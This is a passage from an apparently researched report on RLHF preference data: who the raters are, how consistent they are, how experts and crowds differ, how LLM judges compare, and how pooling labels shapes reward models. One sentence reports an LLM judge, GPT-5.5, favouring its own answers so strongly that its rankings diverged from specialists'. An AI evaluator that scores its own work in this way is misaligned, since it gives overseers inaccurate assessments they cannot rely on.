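Only 19 of OpenAI's roughly 40 raters answered its voluntary survey. The nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers to that question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person from each of seven other countries. One more reply could have moved any of these figures by several points. Chalkidis treats the survey's figure of 53% Southeast Asian as the share of raters living in that region, but it refers to ethnicity.

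OpenAI's earlier raters were more likely to be White and American, according to a survey of 21 of them in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). A company's rater pool can evidently change a lot between projects, so old demographic figures are a poor guide to who trained a newer model.

### What developers have disclosed since

Chalkidis read the documentation for six families of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Nearly all the detail about raters came from the early projects. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models added nothing about how the company hired or trained its raters. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said that outside platforms engaged and managed the workers who chose between outputs.

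Google said it considered gender, age and ethnicity for some of its data projects, but did not say whether those projects included preference data for its Gemini models. For Llama 2, Meta described tests of reading, writing and understanding of its guidelines, but these applied to people who wrote example answers. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons but did not report how many people made them or who they were. Chalkidis found no information about how raters were selected for Google's Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen models.

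Companies that say little about their raters may be protecting trade secrets, or may think there is little new to report. Chalkidis also points out that developers increasingly train on data generated by other models, and that some recent documents do not make clear whether human preferences played any part. Some companies may therefore say little about raters because they rely on them less.

Academic papers have gaps too. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an LLM to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, about 80% of the LLM's answers matched those that human readers had agreed on.

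| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers disclosed less when people evaluated a model's outputs than when they built a data set. Readers of such an evaluation will often know that the raters were crowdworkers, for example, but not what the researchers taught them to reward. Some researchers may have trained their annotators without mentioning it. The sample also favours papers that emphasise human annotation, so reporting in other papers may be worse.

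### How much demographics matter

Raters' backgrounds clearly affect some labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which demographic traits influenced judgments of offensive language, and social and political attitudes influenced labels for sexism. The evidence is less clear for ordinary preferences between chatbot replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues included annotators from five countries in their comparison, but the effect of nationality cannot be separated from the effects of different requests and instructions.

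Taubenfeld and colleagues collected about 23,000 choices from 550 raters. In each dilemma, raters chose between two actions, one of which displayed a trait such as empathy. For example, a manager who fears layoffs could admit this to an anxious team or hide it. A group's support rate is the share of its choices that favoured the action displaying the trait. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest support rates among three nationality groups (American, English and other) and among four age groups.

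| Trait | Largest gap by nationality | Largest gap by age |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 3 points | 3 points |
| Emotion regulation | 4 points | 5 points |
| Empathy | 0 points | 6 points |
| Impulsiveness | 2 points | 2 points |

The largest gap was between raters aged 18 to 34, who chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, and the older groups, who chose it 41 or 42% of the time. Age explains less than 0.2% of the variation in these choices, as calculated from the published rates. The rest reflects differences between dilemmas as well as between people.

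However, similar support rates do not prove that the groups made similar choices. Suppose younger raters choose empathy in every family dilemma and in no work dilemma, while older raters do the reverse. If there are equally many dilemmas of each kind, both groups support empathy 50% of the time but disagree about every dilemma. About 93% of the ratings came from American and English raters, so the study also can't rule out larger differences between other countries. The raters were choosing what a person should do, whereas preference data usually record which of two AI outputs someone likes better.

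A real difference between groups can still be a poor guide to any one person's scores. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each score the same reply from 0 to 100. The groups average 60 and 64, each with a standard deviation of 20. With this many people, chance alone would very rarely produce a 4-point gap. But group membership explains only about 1% of the variation in scores. If you picked one person from each group at random, the person from the higher-scoring group would give the higher score only about 56% of the time.

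Small gaps can still matter to a developer because training uses the average. If opinion is almost evenly divided, a slightly different mix of raters can change which reply the majority prefers. Training can also amplify a consistent preference, as Meta's experiment with hearts showed.

*Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) recommends treating a rater pool like a survey sample. The developer would define the population it wants to represent, recruit people to match, and give extra weight to groups that are still underrepresented. Suppose 30 of 40 raters are under 35, but only 40% of the model's users are. If 60% of the younger raters and 50% of the older ones prefer a warm reply, the unweighted result is 57.5% and the weighted one is 54%. But each of the ten older raters now counts for 6% of the result instead of 2.5%, so one careless rater among them could distort it more than the original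 imbalance did.

Recruiting raters who match the population would not remove the influence of screening and guidelines. Chalkidis cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models trained on human preferences tended to reflect the views of liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans. Americans were a small minority of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey. If the models in the 2023 study learned from a similar pool, the raters' nationality is unlikely to be the main reason for this tendency.

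### Whether a recorded choice is a preference

Averaging people's preferences assumes that they have them. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to be answering without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this often happens when people rate AI outputs. In other cases, raters form a preference on the spot, based on what they happen to notice.

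Much of Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence comes from PRISM, a data set that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024 to capture feedback on chatbots from people of different cultures. Some participants scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once, so PRISM also shows how much one person's scores vary. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of these repeat scores. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

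They also report that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 20%. Both could be true if a few people with many pairs were very consistent, or if the 56% excludes participants with no inconsistent pairs. The overall figure is easier to interpret.

In 44 of the inconsistent cases, one person gave different scores to identical replies from the same model to the same message. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello". Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, to the absence of a real preference, and 14, including the answer about West, to preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to task confusion or inattention and one to a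 genuine but unsettled view.

These categories depend on the researchers' reading of each case. Someone who gives "Hello" three different scores might have no opinion of the reply, or might have been comparing it with replies they had just read. The 44 cases were also selected for being inconsistent, so they can't show how often people lack preferences in general.

In a second data set, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, not the AI's outputs. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, people's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request in different words.

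Less consistent people also tended to see less harm, with ratings averaging about 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. If the inconsistency had been random, it would have pushed ratings up about as often as down. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. A developer who drops inconsistent raters may therefore end up with a stricter safety standard without intending to.

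Removing people at random would also reverse some close decisions, so the 18.6% does not mean that nearly a fifth of the original verdicts were wrong. The scale may explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer probably could not remove it by recruiting different kinds of people.

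Repeating questions also doesn't show whether raters understand a word the same way. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency test, so a developer would have to ask them how they understood the word.

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, described in the first section, is closer to ordinary preference data. Participants judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, but they favoured the same answer again in only 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. A personal connection to a request evidently does not guarantee a stable choice. The true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, so in some of the other 24 comparisons they may have lost their preference rather than reversed it.

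A repeat rate of 68% is compatible with fairly strong preferences. Suppose a person picks the answer they generally favour with probability a each time, and ties are impossible. They make the same choice twice with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Someone who repeats 68% of their choices could be picking their generally favoured answer 80% of the time, because they would pick that answer twice with probability 0.64 and the other answer twice with probability 0.04. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on weak preferences like these. They are concerned about choices that reflect no preference at all, or that depend on features such as wording or order.

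### Fatigue, stress and the rater's state

A rater's choices might also change over a shift or a difficult month. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose auditing preference data for changes linked to a rater's state, meaning their mood, attention and ability to regulate emotion while working. They suspect that stressful conditions could alter what raters reward, particularly in emotionally supportive conversations.

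They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of the effect. They acknowledge that there is less direct evidence of psychological strain in people who compare chatbot replies than in people who label harmful content, the source of most public evidence. The same workers may do both jobs, so strain from labeling could affect their comparisons. The conversations they compare might also distress them.

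The mathematical argument doesn't depend on how common such strain is. Suppose rested raters are evenly divided between a warm reply and a plain one, while strained raters choose the warm one 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, the warm reply wins 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70%, or 58%, of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula would give the warm reply a score about 0.32 points higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove that lead, and checking agreement between raters might not reveal it.

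If some raters' states favoured warmth and others' favoured plainness to the same degree, the effects would largely cancel out. Preference data sets usually lack the information needed to tell whether this is happening, such as how long a rater had been working, when they last took a break and what they had labelled before. A developer could record these details and show raters some of the same pairs at the start and end of a shift, or before and after labelling harmful content. If their choices shifted in the same direction each time, and by more than they did between two rested sessions, that would be evidence that working conditions were affecting the labels.

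## Experts and non-experts judging the same outputs

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the choices of crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. None of them had asked for the answers or had to approve them, unlike the clinicians who sign messages to their own patients. The two groups therefore had the same role but different expertise.

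Jha's main analysis covers the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups disagreed on 23.6% of these comparisons. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. Yet both groups' choices produced the same ranking of the six models.

Jha found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, another collection of comparisons between six models. The benchmark's authors and experts recruited for the project gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and chose opposite winners on 8.5%, but the ranking of the models did not change. These two knowledgeable groups reversed each other's choices about as often as crowdworkers and experts did in MultiPref, so expertise may not explain the reversals there. MultiPref can't settle the question because it has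 no second pair of crowdworkers to compare with the first.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

Suppose crowdworkers prefer model A to model B in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, and experts reverse 92 of those 1,000 verdicts. If 48 of the reversals switch from A to B and 44 switch from B to A, A still wins 546 comparisons. If all 92 switched from A to B, A would win only 458 and lose to B.

In MultiPref, the reversals mostly cancelled out. Switching between experts and non-experts changed no model's win rate by more than 2.8 percentage points. The gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and Jha estimates that the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping places.

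Longer rankings usually have smaller gaps between neighboring models. Assuming evenly spaced models, Jha puts the chance that at least one model changes place at 28% for six models, 86% for ten and nearly 100% for twenty. Jha also found a change in 28% of resamples of the real comparisons, but the match with the six-model estimate looks like a coincidence, because the real gaps were far from even and the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Applying Jha's method to the real gaps gives about 60%. The exact probabilities are therefore doubtful, but a ranking clearly depends more on who judged the models when they are closely matched.

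The results also depend on how disagreements between two raters of the same kind are settled. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all comparisons. Across the full collection, the share of comparisons where experts and non-experts picked opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule used. One of the rules Jha tried changed the rank of four of the six models.

Jha suspects that reward models inherit more of the disagreement than rankings do, because they learn from individual choices. That seems right for consistent differences, such as experts always marking down a certain kind of error. But random reversals should partly cancel out in training as well as in rankings. Jha did not train any reward models to test the idea.

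### Which humans an LLM judge resembles

Companies often validate an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Jha tested three openly available models as judges on samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons and kept only the cases in which a judge gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped positions. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

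A company that validated one of these judges against crowdworkers would overestimate how well the judge could replace experts. Training a model on the judge's verdicts could also pull the model towards the crowd's preferences. Jha suggests that the judges' developers may have trained them on crowdworkers' choices, but has not tested this. The judge least affected by the order of the answers also leaned least towards the crowd.

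Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reports the opposite result for news summaries. The study used SummEval, in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated 1,600 summaries by 16 systems. On average, the largest LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Larger judges generally matched the experts better, but no judge matched the crowdworkers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also finds that two judges were closer to SummEval's experts than to its crowdworkers on every quality except fluency.

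Each SummEval crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so they were not answering at random. But their scores depended on the article, and hardly at all on which system had written the summary. The system explained about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18–34% for the experts. Perhaps the crowdworkers were reacting to the article's subject. Whatever the reason, averaging more of their ratings would not reveal which system was best, although averaging worked well in MultiPref.

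Expertise may not be the whole explanation here either. SummEval's experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's first scores before giving their second, while the crowdworkers rated them once, without seeing anyone else's scores.

Other comparisons between LLM judges and experts have had mixed results. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reported that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time and AI annotators about 64%, but AI models have improved greatly since then. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges generally agreed with medical specialists on which AI model was best, but not on how the others ranked. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings were slightly negatively correlated with the specialists'.

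LLM judges can also agree with one another without agreeing with experts. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 12 models as judges of replies to hateful posts. When comparing replies to the same post, even the model closest to the experts had a kappa of 0.11 with them, compared with an average of 0.39 with the other models.

### Trained and general readers of literary prose

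In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared how expert and general readers judged fiction and literary nonfiction. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro, in passages of up to 450 words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by each author.

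Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose either the better-written passage or the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online.

The researchers describe the experts as having a six- to eightfold preference for human writing. But those figures compare two sets of odds, and exaggerate how often the experts chose the human passage. If p is the chance that a reader picks the AI passage, the odds are p/(1 − p) for the AI passage and (1 − p)/p for the human one. Dividing the first by the second gives

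(p / (1 − p))²

For writing quality, the published ratio was 0.13, so p is about 0.27. The experts therefore still strongly preferred the human passage, picking it about 73% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, which means they trained it further on a smaller collection of text. They cut each author's books into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained that author's copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passages that the writers had been asked to imitate out of the training.

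| How often readers chose the AI passage | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted AI, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned AI, better written | 58% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted AI are calculated from the published odds ratios. Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference and strengthened the general readers'. The prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large change.

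Clichés explain part of the reversal. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages as machine-written, and experts tended to reject the passages it scored as most machine-like. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of this link. After fine-tuning, the detector flagged only 3% of AI passages, and clichés no longer had a measurable effect. General readers did not penalise machine-like passages even before fine-tuning.

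The experts agreed with one another much more than the general readers did (kappas of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.08 to 0.26). The experts may have recognised the same faults, or learned the same taste in similar writing programmes. They also had more reason to read carefully, because they earned $75 or $100 for ten comparisons while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Since the experts had written all the human passages, they may have favoured work that resembled their own.

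A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), compared the same 28 experts with 131 general readers, taking a majority vote on each pair. For writing quality, the experts favoured the human passage in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62.2% after it. The general readers favoured the AI passage both times, in 56.0% of pairs before fine-tuning and 68.9% after.

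The 82.7% is consistent with the lower figure in the table. If three readers choose independently and each has a 73% chance of preferring the human passage, the majority will prefer it about 82% of the time. After fine-tuning, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant in the follow-up but remained significant in the larger 2025 study.

Readers also explained their choices, with experts averaging 126 words and general readers 79. General readers often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, while experts paid more attention to imagery and the narrator's perspective. One general reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for writing them. That is a reasonable preference about quality, but the long sentences were part of what made the imitation accurate.

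When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told the experts which AI passages they had preferred, many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. One worried about having looked mainly for readability and overlooked originality. Despite their training, the experts were evidently swayed by fluent prose.

### Expert and crowd ratings of empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines how different evaluators judge empathy in 200 text conversations where one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote the supportive replies, so the study does not test how well AI expresses empathy. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three LLMs answered 21 questions drawn from four sets of guidelines.

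| Whose ratings | Median kappa across the 21 questions |
|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.58 |
| Experts with an LLM judge | 0.60 |
| Experts with crowdworkers | 0.33 |

The LLM judge in the table is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other two LLM judges gave similar ratings. These kappas give partial credit when two ratings are close, so they are not directly comparable with unweighted kappas.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The two groups also read some replies very differently. When one supporter answered a complaint with "Yea, we all wish things were different", experts considered the reply dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody goes through. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

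In 48% of the conversations that experts had marked as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in the reply. No two experts disagreed in this way.

However, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had asked for support. Some questions asked how much a reply would make its recipient feel understood, accepted or cared for, and some recipients had rated this themselves. On six of these questions, the crowd's ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with the recipients' ratings, compared with 0.11 for the experts. Recipients know best how a reply made them feel, so the experts' agreement with one another was a poor sign of accuracy on these questions.

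Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both have given generous scores out of politeness, which would make the groups look more alike than they were. Even so, an LLM judge that matches experts may assess technique well but be poor at judging how a reply feels to its recipient.

### Better detection or different taste

Experts may notice faults that other people miss, or they may have learned to like different things. In the kettle example, a consumer lawyer might see that the shop's apology misstates the customer's rights, an error most customers would want to know about. A professional copywriter might dislike the same apology because it opens with a stock phrase, though most customers wouldn't care.

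If experts are catching real faults, a developer who relies on approval from untrained raters can miss serious problems. But training on experts' choices could make a product less appealing to the people who use it if the experts just have different tastes. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing non-experts what the experts objected to and letting them choose again. People who had missed a fault should often change their minds, while people with a different taste should mostly keep their choice. None of the studies described here did this.

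*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that experts notice more. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Raters then looked for several behaviours, including endorsement, which meant agreeing with the poster's account of what caused the problem or who was in the wrong.

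When both clinically trained raters found endorsement in a reply, a majority of lay raters also found it in only 60% of cases. Lay raters were better at recognising its absence, with 86% accuracy. Two LLM judges largely agreed with the clinically trained raters.

These raters judged whether a behaviour was present, not whether they liked it, so taste is a less likely explanation. Failing to notice the behaviour could also affect raters' preferences. The friend version endorsed posters' views more often than the therapist version, but lay raters found the two about equally helpful and desirable. However, lay raters may have understood the definitions differently from the researchers, who developed them with a clinical psychologist. A lay rater might also have noticed that a reply agreed with the poster and thought a friend should agree.

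Some crowdworkers saw understanding in dismissive replies, which also supports the idea that experts notice more. The support-seekers' own ratings instead suggest a difference in taste, or at least in what makes someone feel cared for. The results on literary prose fit both explanations. Experts may have noticed clichés that general readers overlooked, or general readers may have seen them and not minded. Experts didn't know which passages came from AI in either test, so the reversal after fine-tuning suggests that they had been objecting to features of the prose.

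MultiPref's choices alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations, because they show that experts and crowdworkers preferred different answers but not what either group had noticed.

### When experts disagree with one another

Hiring experts does not guarantee a consistent standard. In MultiPref, the two experts disagreed on half of all comparisons. In the study of physicians rating drafted messages, described earlier, agreement was barely better than chance. This inconsistency matters for any test that relies on expert graders, such as GDPval (discussed in "Choosing evaluators for benchmarks, releases and certification").

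In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide together, then rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. In a single psychiatrist's scores, real differences between replies accounted for only 9 to 30% of the variation, depending on which of the eight qualities was rated.

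Low figures like these can arise partly because the replies are similar, which leaves little real difference to detect. The psychiatrists' scores were on average only about half a point from their shared mean, but some disagreements were large and consistent.

The clearest disagreement was over how well a reply explained the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave high scores only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and this psychiatrist gave 92% of them a score of 2. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that the second psychiatrist scored at 4, the stricter one scored 163 at 2. More practice with the scoring guide would probably not have resolved this, because the two disagreed about what an AI should tell its users.

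Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest over suicide and self-harm. Ratings of replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were about 0.60 points from the mean, almost the same as for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The figure for replies about ADHD was 0.46. This difference is modest but worrying, because mistakes about suicide can be fatal.

An expert's standard can also shift over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals. When the researchers asked for some scores again about three months later, only 37.5% were unchanged, while 37.5% had risen and 25% had fallen, each by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they show that experts change their minds but can't establish how often they do.

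The researchers also tried to make a small language model imitate each expert by editing part of its internal workings. For seven of the nine experts, the imitation was less accurate when it used their written scoring criteria and professional background than when it used their background alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. But the experts wrote down their criteria after the original scoring, so they may have misremembered their reasons. The editing method may also have made poor use of good descriptions.

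Experts can agree fairly well when a question has a clearer answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers to clinical questions were correct, and the average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61. A developer could narrow some disagreements by asking evaluators questions with clearer answers. For example, the psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a reply told the user that it came from an AI, even if they disagreed about whether it should have.

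## What happens when labels from different roles are combined

A developer that collects labels from customers, managers and experts usually wants to train one model. The simplest approach is to pool all the labels and fit one reward model to them. Each group then has influence in proportion to its share of the labels, which often depends on who was cheapest to recruit. Pooling therefore determines how much a customer's opinion counts against an expert's, even if nobody chose that weighting.

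### Two ways to combine the same labels

Suppose the kettle shop's customers prefer reply A to reply B 70% of the time, while consumer lawyers prefer it 20% of the time. If customers supply a share w of the labels, pooled support for A is

0.7w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.5w

The reward model scores A higher if more than half of the combined labels favor A, which happens when customers supply more than 60% of the labels. If customers supply 65%, A scores higher. If the developer then buys more labels from lawyers and the customers' share falls to 55%, B scores higher, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

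The developer could instead fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group and average the scores, again giving customers a weight of w. The customers' choices put A ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. The lawyers' choices put it behind by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. A's average lead is

0.85w − 1.39(1 − w)

which is positive only if w is above about 0.62. At w = 0.61, pooling picks A with 50.5% support, while averaging picks B by 0.02 points.

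Pooling labels and averaging Bradley–Terry scores can give different results because the scores become disproportionately large as a group nears unanimity. Suppose customers choose A over B 70% of the time and lawyers choose A only 2% of the time. For A to tie with B, customers would need 71% of the weight under pooling and 82% under averaging. Neither method is neutral, since pooling counts choices and averaging gives extra influence to whichever group is closer to unanimous.

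Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how the mix of labels affects a single reward model. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes and varied the size of each group.

| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
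| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than chance. A developer could easily miss this, because overall accuracy would be about 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1 if the test labels had the same mix as the training labels.

### How a third output changes the winner

Now suppose there are three replies. Customers supply 60% of the labels and always rank the replies A, B, C. Lawyers supply the other 40% and always rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each reply wins.

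| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

If every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gives B the highest score, about 0.3 points above A. It therefore predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although A won 60% of their comparisons. A would score highest if C were left out. C is nobody's first choice, but including it raises B's score relative to A's because everyone prefers B to C, whereas the lawyers prefer C to A.

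Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this is a general result. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's role. With unlimited labels, pairs picked uniformly at random and a sufficiently flexible reward model, fitting one set of scores ranks outputs by their *Borda count*. This is a voting rule that ranks each candidate by its average success against the others. (Their formula also counts a comparison of each output with itself as half a win, which changes the averages in the table but not their order.)

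Raters, like voters, can manipulate a Borda count. If the customers pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.6. Customers clicking on a chatbot's buttons are unlikely to plan this, but paid experts who know how the developer will use their labels might.

Pooling is not always a problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted scores usually rank outputs by their average value to evaluators if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output's value. Ordinary carelessness may roughly meet this condition, but a disagreement between customers and lawyers about refunds does not, because it affects some replies much more than others.

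The Borda result also means that the winner depends on which outputs the developer compares. In the example, if the developer draws both replies in each comparison at random from the same collection, A wins when C makes up less than a fifth of that collection, and B wins when C makes up more. The developer might change C's share just by updating the model that writes the replies.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO has the same problem. They tested for it with 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the possible answers as outputs. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the winner for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting about 23% of the appearances from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.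 These percentages may not carry over to preference data about chatbot replies, since they come from survey answers, but the problem can evidently arise without a contrived example.

### Why more labels do not help

A choice between two outputs doesn't show how much the choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that advises students and learns from their feedback. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which spares most users a small annoyance but seriously harms the few students who need them.

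One remedy would be to rank outputs by their average value across all evaluators, so that strong preferences count for more, but Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn this ranking from anonymous choices, however many there are. In the example with two replies, suppose A wins 50.5% of the labels. The same labels could result if every evaluator leaned very slightly towards A, in which case A has the higher average value, or if 61% of the labels came from customers and 39% from lawyers with the preferences described above, in which case B does.

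Pooling labels can also favour an output that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. A medium summary beats each of the others about 50.3% of the time, so it wins the Borda count even though its average value is the lowest. That might be a sensible compromise for a newsletter with a single edition, but a chatbot could ask each reader what length they want.

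Averaging values is also risky, because it gives more weight to people with stronger preferences, and they are not always the people a developer should listen to. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, several newer training methods make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but some of the theory behind them is still preliminary.

### Recording who made each choice

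The easiest improvement is to record which labels came from the same person, even without recording who that person is. If A wins half of all comparisons, developers can use these links to help determine whether everyone is indifferent or the evaluators form two groups with opposite preferences. Shirali and colleagues use the links to estimate how widely preferences vary, then correct DPO for that variation. In a small simulation, the correction moved the trained model closer to the one that would maximise average value. The correction is only approximate, however, and developers cannot use it to identify which group contains their customers.

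If the developer also records each evaluator's role, the reward model can take the role as an input. The score r(request, output) becomes r(request, output, role), and the Bradley–Terry formula stays the same. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) does this by adding a description of the evaluator's group to the request. The reward model can then learn that customers like an immediate refund and managers want a photograph first, while still using both groups' labels to learn the preferences they share.

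The developer must still decide which role to specify when using the reward model. This is easy for a tool with one kind of user but harder for a drafted reply that a manager has to approve and a customer will read, because the draft that scores highest for the manager may not score highest for the customer.

Another risk is that the reward model makes too little use of the added information. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 existing reward models adapt to what a user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles and a version of the request to suit each answer. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", the versions included a request for a precise legal definition and one for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best reward model gave the intended answer the highest score 49% of the time, compared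 with 25% for guessing.

These reward models were not trained on role labels, and a model that was might do better. The test also concerned style, which a request can describe explicitly. "This evaluator is a manager" is much vaguer, so the reward model would have to learn from the labels what managers want.

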